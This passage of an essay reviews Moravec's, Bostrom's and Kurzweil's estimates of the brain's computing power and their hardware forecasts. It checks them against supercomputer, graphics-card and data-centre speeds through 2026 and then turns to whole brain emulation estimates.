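log2(100,000,000 / 500) = 17.6 doublings

This gives about 2016 if speed doubles every 12 months, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months. Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" suitable cheap computers would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030. But he put the present rate at a doubling every 12 months, which gives about 2016. The date falls in the 2020s only if the doubling time is roughly 15 to 21 months.

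Moravec thought manufacturers could stretch existing techniques for another decade and reach more than 100,000 MIPS on a chip. Going from 500 to 100,000 MIPS in ten years requires a doubling about every 16 months, and at that rate a computer would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2021. This pace was slower than the growth he reported for the late 1990s, which implied an earlier date than the one he published.

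Moravec knew that many engineers expected progress to stall. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers had warned that progress would soon end. It sped up instead, because manufacturers turned to solutions that already existed in research laboratories. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, as details approached 0.1 micrometres, and Moravec expected the industry to overcome the limits again, perhaps with components that exploit quantum effects. This history is a fair reason to distrust predictions of an imminent halt, but a weaker reason to expect another 17 doublings on schedule.

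Those dates are for cheap computers, because Moravec thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on one artificial human. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, about the speed a general-purpose computer would need to match Deep Blue at chess.

The commentator David Villa thought $20 million a modest price for proof that a machine can have human-level intelligence, since physicists spent far more to decide between theories of particles. He added that if $20 million bought a machine close to the human level, $30 or $40 million might buy one beyond it, which could then help to build cheaper and better successors. Moravec replied that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions, since the buyer would also have to keep the computer supplied with work and staff, and that too few people believed it would pay off. Atomic physics had been just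 as poorly funded until the bomb made governments take an interest. He was happy to keep working patiently "towards AI around 2020", although his article had allowed half a century for human-level conversation.

Villa's case looks stronger beside Moravec's plan to train robots on factory computers and copy the results. Moravec already had a small example in Sphinx II, a speech recognition program from Carnegie Mellon that learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. A company that sold copies of a trained program could spread the price of an expensive training computer over millions of sales, so the comparison with a single human employee would no longer apply. However, each copy still needs a machine to run on, and hardly anyone would buy a copy while that machine costs millions. Moravec's argument about price therefore still applies to using the programs, if not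 to the research that produces them.

If a robot needs 100 million MIPS, a factory computer a thousand times as powerful, used for training, needs 100 billion MIPS. Supercomputers ran at about 3 million MIPS in 1998, so they would need 15 doublings to reach that speed. They would reach it in 2013 if each doubling took 12 months, or in 2020 or 2021 if each took 18 months. On these assumptions, the training computer would arrive slightly before the cheap robot brain, so waiting for it would not have pushed back the forecast date.

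Special-purpose chips might have brought the date forward. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. An engineer could add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and reprogram it for other tasks. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available and that the rest was "merely" programming. By Moravec's estimate, matching the brain would take 30 such machines, with about $180,000 worth of chips. But Deep Blue's chips are equivalent to 3 million MIPS only when they play chess. The general-purpose part of the machine managed about 1,000 MIPS, and there is no reason to expect the chess figure to apply to other problems.

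Moravec had learned to distrust unusual hardware. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He told Clemmensen that special hardware sometimes helped, as with graphics, but that its advantage could be short-lived.

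### Bostrom's lower and upper limits

Bostrom paired Moravec's 10^14 with an estimate of his own that counts every signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second and treated it as close to the maximum. He thought the true value could be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the brain's background noise, which makes many of the signals redundant. The assumed firing rate also raises the figure. At one signal per second, the top of the range Carlsmith later used, the result is a hundred times smaller.

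He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used Moore's law to extend the trend. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom applied the law to computing speed and tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months. He got 2004 to 2008 for the lower limit and 2015 to 2024 for the upper one. The upper dates match the unrounded target of 2.5 × 10^17 almost exactly, whereas a target of exactly 10^17 would give about 2014 and 2022.

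From this Bostrom concluded that hardware for human-equivalent AI would probably exist before the end of 2025 and might exist as early as 2004. Because the first such machines would not belong to AI researchers, he allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get equally fast computers, or less if funders came to appreciate what was at stake. Adding the full ten years gives about 2014 to 2018 for the lower limit and about 2025 to 2034 for the upper limit. These dates assume a well-funded laboratory, while Moravec's assume that the price has fallen to $1,000.

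He was also more guarded about Moore's law, doubting that it had much predictive power beyond about 15 years, or after 2012. His dates for the upper limit, unlike those for the lower limit, fall after that point. He defended the later dates only by saying that promising technologies were under development and that he saw no direct reason for the law to fail.

Bostrom noticed that the lower estimate, Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, assumed very efficient software. It allowed only 1,000 operations per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one. Nobody knew how to write such programs for most of the brain. Bostrom pointed out that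 people might discover these shortcuts only after building a working artificial brain without them. If so, the first human-level system would need hardware nearer to his upper limit, and the dates of 2004 to 2008 would be more than a decade too early, even if Moravec's number was accurate.

### Kurzweil's twenty million billion

Kurzweil used fewer connections per neuron than Bostrom and a higher rate:

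10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He called this a conservatively high estimate and noted that others were 10 to 1,000 times lower. The 200 is the most doubtful number, because every connection would have to work constantly at full speed to reach it. If each connection instead carries one signal per second and each signal takes one operation, the same calculation gives Moravec's figure of 10^14.

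Kurzweil wrote that in 1997, $2,000 worth of neural computer chips, which are built to imitate networks of neurons, could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. He expected their power to double every year. After 23 doublings, in 2020, they would reach about 2 × 10^16, his figure for the brain. He gave 2020 as the date for a $1,000 computer, but his starting price was $2,000, which should add one more year. He expected ordinary personal computers, whose hardware is less suited to the job, to match the brain in 2025, and supercomputers to match it in about 2010. IBM was then building a supercomputer that could do 10^13 operations per second, which would reach his figure for the brain after eleven yearly doublings.

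Kurzweil had already used the brain figure of 2 × 10^16 in his 1992 column, but there he expected a personal neural computer to reach it in 2012. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a neural computer that performed 128 million connection calculations per second. He argued that Moore's law doubled both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one every 18 months, which quadruples the total. By 1999 he had lengthened that period to two years, and this change alone explains the delay. The RN100 was 27 doublings short of the brain, which takes about 20 years at one doubling every nine months and 27 years at one every twelve. Counted from 1992, that moves the date from 2012 to about 2020.

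Kurzweil also changed his account of how fast computing power had grown. In 1992 he wrote that it had doubled every 18 months since the beginning of the century. In the 1999 book he gave a doubling time of three years from 1910 to 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by the late 1990s. He saw this shortening as a general law, which he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. He expected new kinds of circuit to continue the growth after Moore's law ended around 2020.

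Kurzweil also claimed that the unused capacity of computers on the internet already exceeded the power of a human brain. Bostrom mentioned a project that hoped to collect 10^13 operations per second from 100,000 volunteers, or 10^8 from each computer. At that rate, it would take 200 million computers to reach Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power, 2 × 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil wrote of the "millions of computers" on the internet. A few million would have been enough to meet Moravec's estimate but far too few to meet Kurzweil's.

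In a published discussion, a sceptic suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil (2000) replied that this would hardly matter, because a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by 17 years and a billionfold error by 26 years. He was counting on growth to speed up further, since at one doubling a year the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. If speed doubled only every 18 months, a millionfold error would mean a delay of 30 years. His forecast therefore depended more on continued growth than on an accurate estimate of the brain's complexity.

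In Edge's *The Singularity*, published in the next decade, Kurzweil again expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second in about twenty years. According to the publisher's note in his 2024 book, he predicted human-level intelligence by 2029 in both *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The summary of the 2029 chapter in the 1999 book describes machines that claim to be conscious and whose claims most people accept. By 2029, he calculated, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a thousand brains.

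| | Operations per second | Best supercomputers | $1,000 computer | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004 to 2008 (lower limit), 2015 to 2024 (upper limit) | No date | A case for superhuman AI by 2033 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | About 2008 | 2020s | Within about fifty years |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | About 2010 | About 2020 | 2029 |

### Where the software would come from

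All three accepted that a fast computer needs the right program. Kurzweil called the software of intelligence "equally important" and predicted human-level AI nine years after the $1,000 brain-equivalent computer. That interval can't be calculated from hardware speed because it depends on how quickly people learn to build minds, and the forecasters had much less evidence about that.

Moravec relied on the link between computer speed and ability that he had seen in his own field. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. He judged that 10,000 MIPS would let it find objects in a cluttered scene, because programs could already do that in about an hour on a 10 MIPS machine. The progression is evidence for this link in vision, where researchers knew roughly what to compute and needed machines fast enough to do it in time.

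Duch doubted that it extended to other problems. He listed several that speed might not solve, including how to represent complex knowledge, how to give a machine common sense, and whether intelligence needs a body. He wrote that finding the right structure was fairly simple for chess, much harder for the board game Go, and harder still for everyday thinking. Researchers couldn't simply copy the brain either, because they could simulate a few neurons well or many neurons badly, and they still didn't know what many of the brain's structures and connections did.

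Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers used in AI research had been a hundred million times too weak. The comparison makes a good case that the early programs could not have succeeded, but it doesn't show that a large enough computer will. Bostrom gave a counterexample in his own paper, noting that whales and dolphins can have much larger cortices than humans, yet lack our abstract understanding and language. He thought the missing ingredient might be something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, but researchers would still have to find it.

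Moravec told Hanson that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. Hanson asked whether AI would still improve in step with hardware if that knowledge had to be collected first. Moravec conceded that larger systems would need far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a robot industry would pay for this work, because robots must handle the hard parts of seeing and moving that people do for themselves when they use a desktop computer. He expected robots with the perception and movement skills of a lizard by 2010.

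Hanson wanted a model of research that showed how the number of successful experiments depends on both computers and people. Without one, he noted, Moravec's reasoning could lead to the odd policy of stopping research at once and hiring millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That would be the best plan if extra researchers always sped up the work in proportion to their number, but nobody in the exchange thought it would work. Discoveries take time and build on one another, and a forecast based only on computer speed omits that time.

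Bostrom came closest to giving the software a date of its own. He proposed to copy the brain's basic principles, and he estimated that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in 2012. He called the date "a wild guess" and supported it mainly by pointing to the field's progress over the previous 15 years. Engineers would need the brain's learning rules, its initial structure and a supply of sensory experience, which cameras and microphones could provide. He thought the initial structure might be fairly simple, because the cortex is so adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people who lose their sight early use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn such different jobs, neuroscientists may need to discover only a few general rules.

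Bostrom saw little promise in backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, in which a program works backwards from its errors to adjust the strength of each connection. He thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train the largest AI systems, so he underestimated it.

In 1999 Kurzweil also proposed scanning a human brain and copying its circuits into a neural computer, and he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the 21st century. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil (2002) observed that far fewer people now doubted that the hardware would arrive and that the remaining dispute was over software. He compared reverse-engineering the brain to the Human Genome Project, though he acknowledged that scientists had most of the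 genome's raw data but did not yet understand it.

Bostrom wrote in his original abstract that he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. He also put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

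## 2000 to 2026: when computers reached the predicted speeds

None of the supercomputer forecasts that Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil made from 1988 onwards was more than about three years late, and some came true early. Their forecasts for cheap computers are harder to judge. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed both of Moravec's targets early, at least by the makers' figures, but no $1,000 machine has come close to Kurzweil's.

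The table gives sustained speeds for supercomputers. For graphics cards it uses the maker's peak speed and launch price.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Predicted year | Year reached | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 and 1978 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 to 1988 | By 2003 | One-sixth of System X |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | 2003 | System X |
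| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017 | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Any | About 2008 | 2005 | BlueGene/L |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower limit | 10^14 | Any | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 | BlueGene/L |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2020, with 16-bit numbers | GeForce RTX 3080 card |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Any | About 2010 | 2013 | Tianhe-2 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 to 2025 | Not reached | None |
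| Bostrom, 1998, upper limit | 10^17 | Any | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 | Summit |

### Supercomputers

The supercomputer dates come from TOP500, a project that has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993. It uses a test called Linpack, which, as eWeek explains, measures how fast a computer solves dense systems of linear equations, in which almost every unknown appears in every equation. The test gives the computer's sustained speed. A computer's peak speed is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy.

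The date a computer reached a predicted speed can depend on whether peak or sustained speed is used. IBM's ASCI White, which led the lists from November 2000 to November 2001, had a peak speed of 12.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s but sustained only 7.2 × 10^12, according to TOP500's *November 2002* (2002). The first computer to sustain 10^13 FLOP/s was Japan's Earth Simulator, built for climate models. It entered the list in first place in June 2002 at 35.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, almost five times the speed of ASCI White. No other increase in the list's history compares with it, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*.

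Both computers cost far more than the $10 million that Moravec had allowed in *Mind Children*. Virginia Tech reached the target speed within that limit with System X, a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh G5 computers with two processors each. Moravec put its cost at about $6 million and the date at 2004, but System X had already come third on the TOP500 list of November 2003, with 10.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Retellings of the forecast sometimes say it came true in 2008, but by then IBM's Roadrunner was running at 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred times the target.

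The 2003 date is about what Moravec's own rate of improvement implied, but his first forecast was more than a decade too early. He had expected $1 million to buy 10^12 operations per second by 1988 at the latest. One-sixth of System X would have cost about that much and supplied 1.7 × 10^12, though someone might have reached 10^12 for the same price slightly before 2003.

Computers passed Moravec's later figure, 10^14, in the first half of 2005. IBM was assembling BlueGene/L at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and doubled its size between the November 2004 and June 2005 TOP500 lists. The enlarged machine sustained 136.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s and had a peak of 183.5 × 10^12, according to TOP500's *June 2005* (2005). Its peak before the doubling was about half that, which is less than 10^14, so it passed Moravec's figure in 2005 by either measure.

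IBM doubled the machine again that autumn, and it now ran at 280.6 × 10^12 operations per second. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) noted that no other computer had passed 10^14. The eWeek report described BlueGene/L as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which implies that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, the same as Moravec's estimate. By Kurzweil's estimate, BlueGene/L was about one-seventieth as fast as a brain.

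Japan's K computer was the first to sustain 10^16, the top of Merkle's range, running at 10.5 × 10^15 in TOP500's *November 2011* (2011). Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 took slightly longer. Livermore's Sequoia sustained 16.3 × 10^15 in TOP500's *June 2012* (2012), and Titan, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, sustained 17.6 × 10^15 in TOP500's *November 2012* (2012). Sequoia's peak speed was just above 20 × 10^15, so Kurzweil was two years off by that measure. He was three years off by sustained speed, since China's Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 × 10^15 in June 2013. TOP500 (2013) called Tianhe-2's appearance a surprise because it came two years earlier than expected. These dates depend on a few very large purchases, so an error of two or three years is weak evidence about the underlying trend.

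Summit, another Oak Ridge computer, passed Bostrom's upper limit of 10^17 in 2018 and sustained 1.4 × 10^17 by November. He had rounded that limit down from 2.5 × 10^17, which Japan's Fugaku passed in 2020. Both years are within the range of dates he gave.

### A harder test than Linpack

Linpack suits supercomputers because a processor can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. TOP500 also publishes results for a harder test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG). Each unknown in its equations is linked to only a few others, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

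The fastest computer on the 2026 lists, LineShine in Shenzhen, sustains 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack benchmark, about 80 percent of its peak, according to TOP500 (2026). On the HPCG benchmark it sustains 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or one percent of its Linpack speed. It is the only computer in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) above Kurzweil's figure for the brain. El Capitan, at Livermore, is second at 17.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Measured by HPCG, Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was 16 years late.

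Which test is fairer depends on how the computer would be programmed to do a brain's work. Each neuron connects to only several thousand of the brain's tens of billions of neurons, so a program that copied this wiring would resemble HPCG. Developers of current AI systems mostly arrange artificial neurons in dense blocks, which chips process efficiently, so their programs are closer to Linpack. Moravec wanted programs that did the same job as brain tissue without copying it, so he could reasonably have chosen Linpack.

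### What $1,000 buys

A graphics card is a plug-in board that draws the images in computer games. It has to do the same arithmetic for millions of points at once, so it contains thousands of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia began selling the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti in March 2017 for $699, with a peak speed of 11.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That speed exceeded the target in *Mind Children* 13 years before the deadline.

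Counting the price of a whole computer, rather than just a graphics card, makes little difference. Sony's PlayStation 5 cost $499 in 2020 and had a peak speed of 10.3 × 10^12 operations per second. In 2003, Virginia Tech's System X used 1,100 computers to reach the same speed, although it sustained that speed and used more precise numbers.

Numerical precision affects the verdict much more. The speeds given for the card and the PlayStation are for 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen. The GTX 1080 Ti handles these at one thirty-second of its 32-bit speed, or about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the 64-bit precision that TOP500 requires of supercomputers, $1,000 cards have not reached even 10^13 FLOP/s.

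A brain has no obvious need for sixteen-digit numbers. Bostrom allowed 5 bits for each signal, and Moravec allowed 8 bits for the strength of each synapse. Chips work faster with shorter numbers because the units that multiply them are smaller, so more units fit on a chip. Even LineShine, which has no special hardware for shorter numbers, runs 3.6 times as fast in a test that permits them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

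Nvidia's RTX 3080, launched in September 2020 at $699, had a peak speed of about 30 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it could reach 119 × 10^12 by using units designed for neural networks. That is above the 10^14 Moravec had predicted for the 2020s. But he was counting general-purpose instructions, and these units can only multiply and add blocks of numbers. They would hardly speed up a program that spends most of its time comparing things and choosing what to do next.

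If only 32-bit speeds count, whether the forecast came true depends on adjusting for inflation. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 for $999, with a peak of 56 × 10^12 operations per second, and the RTX 5090 for $1,999, with a peak of 105 × 10^12. Only the RTX 5090 passes 10^14. But American consumer prices had almost doubled since 1998, so the $1,000 in Moravec's article was worth about $1,950. Adjusted for inflation, the forecast came true in 2025, provided the buyer already owned a computer and could find the card at its official price.

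The RTX 5080 falls short of Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10^16 operations per second on all of these measures. The highest speed Nvidia quotes for the card is 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second, one-eleventh of the target. That figure is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values, and it assumes that half of them are zeros the card can skip. With 32-bit numbers the card is about 360 times too slow, or eight and a half doublings short.

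Kurzweil assumed that speed per dollar would double every year, but it grew more slowly. From the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 5080, 32-bit speed per dollar rose 3.5-fold in nearly eight years, doubling about every four years. Two cards are a small sample, but researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and estimated that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it doubled between five and six times from 2006 to 2020, about eight fewer than the fourteen doublings Kurzweil expected. The RTX 5080 falls short of his forecast by about the same number of doublings.

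### Memory and communication

Moravec also estimated in 1998 that matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes of memory, or 100 terabytes. Computers that cost $1,000 still have far less. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that amount. In mid-2025 ordinary memory modules cost around $3 per gigabyte, so $1,000 would have bought about 330 gigabytes, still 300 times too little. Memory has since become harder to obtain because operators of AI data centres are buying so much of it, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

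Hard disks are much cheaper than memory. In 2025, 100 terabytes of disk cost between $1,500 and $2,000, which is close to Moravec's price after inflation. But disks are far too slow to replace memory. Moravec divided a computer's memory by its speed to get a "time constant", roughly the time the computer needs to run through its memory once. He found that it was about one second for most computers and for the brain. Five 20-terabyte disks, each delivering 250 megabytes per second, would take 22 hours to read through once.

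For the RTX 5080, the time constant is about 0.0003 seconds if each FLOP counts as one instruction. Moravec wrote that machines with little memory for their speed "seem fast, but unnecessarily limited to small programs." Graphics cards departed from the old balance between speed and memory because drawing a game's images takes a great deal of arithmetic on a modest amount of data.

Supercomputers came closer to his ratio, reaching the predicted memory only a few years after the predicted speed. BlueGene/L had only about 32 terabytes of memory when IBM completed it, but by 2009 Jaguar, Titan's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had about 300.

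The computer also has to move the data. If each of 10^14 synapses receives one signal per second, and the program fetches one byte, the strength of the synapse, for each signal, it must fetch 10^14 bytes per second. The RTX 5080 can fetch slightly less than 10^12 bytes per second from its own memory, so it would be about a hundred times too slow even if all the data fitted there. At 0.1 signals per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it would still be about ten times too slow.

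AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared brains with supercomputers on communication alone in 2015. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network from one point to the next. If the points are neurons and the links are synapses, every spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

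The best computer result AI Impacts had was Sequoia's 0.23 × 10^14, just inside the bottom of the range. Fugaku had passed 10^14 by 2021. In November 2025 Nvidia announced 4.1 × 10^14 on a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips, still below the top of the range. Supercomputers had passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005, so by these figures communication was about fifteen years behind arithmetic, a lag that forecasts counting only operations per second left out.

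### Why the growth slowed

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so chip makers could raise a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, without making it hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock produces more heat, so makers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead.

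According to the TOP500 lists, one of Livermore's computers in 2002 used Intel chips running at 2.4 billion steps per second. LineShine's chips run at 1.55 billion, but TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores. LineShine is 16,000 times as fast as BlueGene/L was in June 2005, because it has 210 times as many cores and each core does 76 times as much work per second. Most of the gain per core comes from doing more arithmetic at every step. LineShine's cores each do about 100 operations per step.

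In 1976 Moravec proposed linking a million processors together. In 2012 Sequoia became the first computer on the TOP500 list to have more than a million cores. His idea for the hardware was sound, but engineers took 36 years to build it instead of the ten he expected. Such a machine is fast only on jobs that can be split into many parts and run at the same time.

More cores also need more electricity. BlueGene/L used 716 kilowatts in June 2005, and LineShine uses 42,220, or 59 times as much. Of the fourteen doublings in speed between them, almost six correspond to higher power use and only eight to greater efficiency. Engineers can't keep adding power at that pace for long, and they can hardly do so at all in a household computer. This is one reason supercomputers kept closer to the forecasts than $1,000 machines did.

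Growth in supercomputer speed eventually slowed too. From Bostrom's starting point of 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997 to Tianhe-2 in June 2013, the speed of the leading machine doubled about every 13 months, close to the fastest rate he had tried. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, it doubled only every 26 months. At the earlier pace, the fastest computer of 2026 would have been about 60 times as fast as LineShine. Bostrom had doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond 2012, and the slowdown came at about that time. The forecasts for 10^14 and 2 × 10^16 did well partly because their target dates came before the slowdown.

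By late 2026 the TOP500 list had almost stopped changing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in November. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever, and the combined speed of all 500 had risen by just 4.4 percent in six months. Tom's Hardware attributes this to demand from AI data centres, which now take most of the new hardware. The list has therefore become a poor guide to the world's fastest computers, and a determined buyer could probably have built a faster one than the 26-month doubling time suggests.

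### Who paid for the computers

Moravec had expected the owners of brain-speed supercomputers to use them for science instead of AI, and at first he was right. The Earth Simulator modelled the climate, and BlueGene/L and Sequoia belonged to the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. AI researchers still weren't using the fastest computers when these reached his figure of 10^14 in 2005.

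His assumption has since proved wrong. According to ITPro, Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 show that the largest known AI data centres have the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100 chips. The two biggest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, account for 2.1 million of these. One H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, ten times Moravec's figure for a brain. Together, the data centres would equal about 160 million brains by his estimate, or 800,000 by Kurzweil's.

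An H100 cost at least $25,000 when it was new. At that price, the chips at the two largest sites alone would cost about $53 billion, enough to buy more than 2,600 of the $20 million machines that Moravec thought too valuable for AI. The owners may have paid less, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but his assumption would still be wrong if they had paid only a tenth as much.

Moravec went wrong by comparing the price of a computer with the price of one human worker. He overlooked his own plan to train robots centrally and copy the results, which spreads the cost of training over many customers. AI companies now do much the same, training a system on a large cluster and then running many copies of it.

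He did not expect most of the copies to stay in data centres, where customers reach them over the internet. Sharing computers this way weakens his argument that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. A $300,000 computer is too expensive for a household, but if 300 customers take turns using it, each needs to cover only $1,000.

Sharing a remote computer is harder for robots, the machines Moravec most wanted to build. A robot carrying boxes through a warehouse can't wait for a distant computer to respond whenever someone steps in front of it, so the price and power consumption of a computer small enough for it to carry still matter. In 2004, Moravec's company Seegrid was fitting self-navigating vehicles with computers that performed about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy.

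## 2005 to 2026: promises to simulate a whole human brain

By 2005 supercomputers had reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had a program that would make a computer think. Some researchers hoped to get one by copying a brain, an approach they called whole brain emulation. If they could record the cells and connections of a particular brain and reproduce them in software, the result might think even though nobody understood how. Several researchers who ran or planned huge brain simulations expected to reach human scale in about ten years, the same interval Moravec had given in 1976.

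### How much detail a copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguished a simulation, which reproduces some of the brain's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

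Emulating a brain is practical only if details below some level can be ignored. A program can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits, because the exact currents in the circuits don't change the answer. Turbulent water has no such level, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain does have such a level, and accepted that emulation would be infeasible if it doesn't.

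They listed eleven levels of detail. For most of them, they estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain in real time and the year when a $1 million supercomputer would reach that speed. The table shows six of the eleven levels.

| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 10^15 | 2008 |
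| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in many small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolism | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteins | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 |

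Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing as level 4. All three require more than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated for programs that match what the brain does without copying its parts.

An experiment described in the roadmap supports the figure for level 5. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer. The machine had 1,045 FLOP/s available for each synapse and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. For a brain with 10^15 synapses, a real-time run would therefore need

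1,045 × 5,942 × 10^15 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is close to the roadmap's 10^22, and about 2,800 times the speed of LineShine, the fastest computer on the 2026 lists.

The roadmap's dates were too early. They imply that speed doubles about every 13 months, as it did for the leading supercomputers until 2013. In 2020, $1 million would have bought about 1,430 of Nvidia's RTX 3080 cards, with a combined peak of 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s even at 16-bit precision. That is one-sixth of the roadmap's forecast for 2019. At the pace after 2013, one doubling every 26 months, moving from level 4 to level 5 would take 29 years instead of 14.

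Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single dates of earlier forecasts with a range. His program repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities such as the level of detail and the budget ($1 million to $1 billion). He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

### Izhikevich simulates one second in fifty days

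On 27 October 2005 Eugene Izhikevich, of The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished simulating a network of 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. According to his website, as quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, so the network ran 4.3 million times slower than a brain. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, patterns of electrical waves that also occur in real brains.

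The 27 processors could not store 10^15 connections, so the program generated each one from a rule whenever it was needed, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. That works only if the connections never change, and *Large brain simulations* reports that the human-sized version left out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns. A rule can produce typical wiring but not the wiring of a particular person, which contains that person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought the method "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

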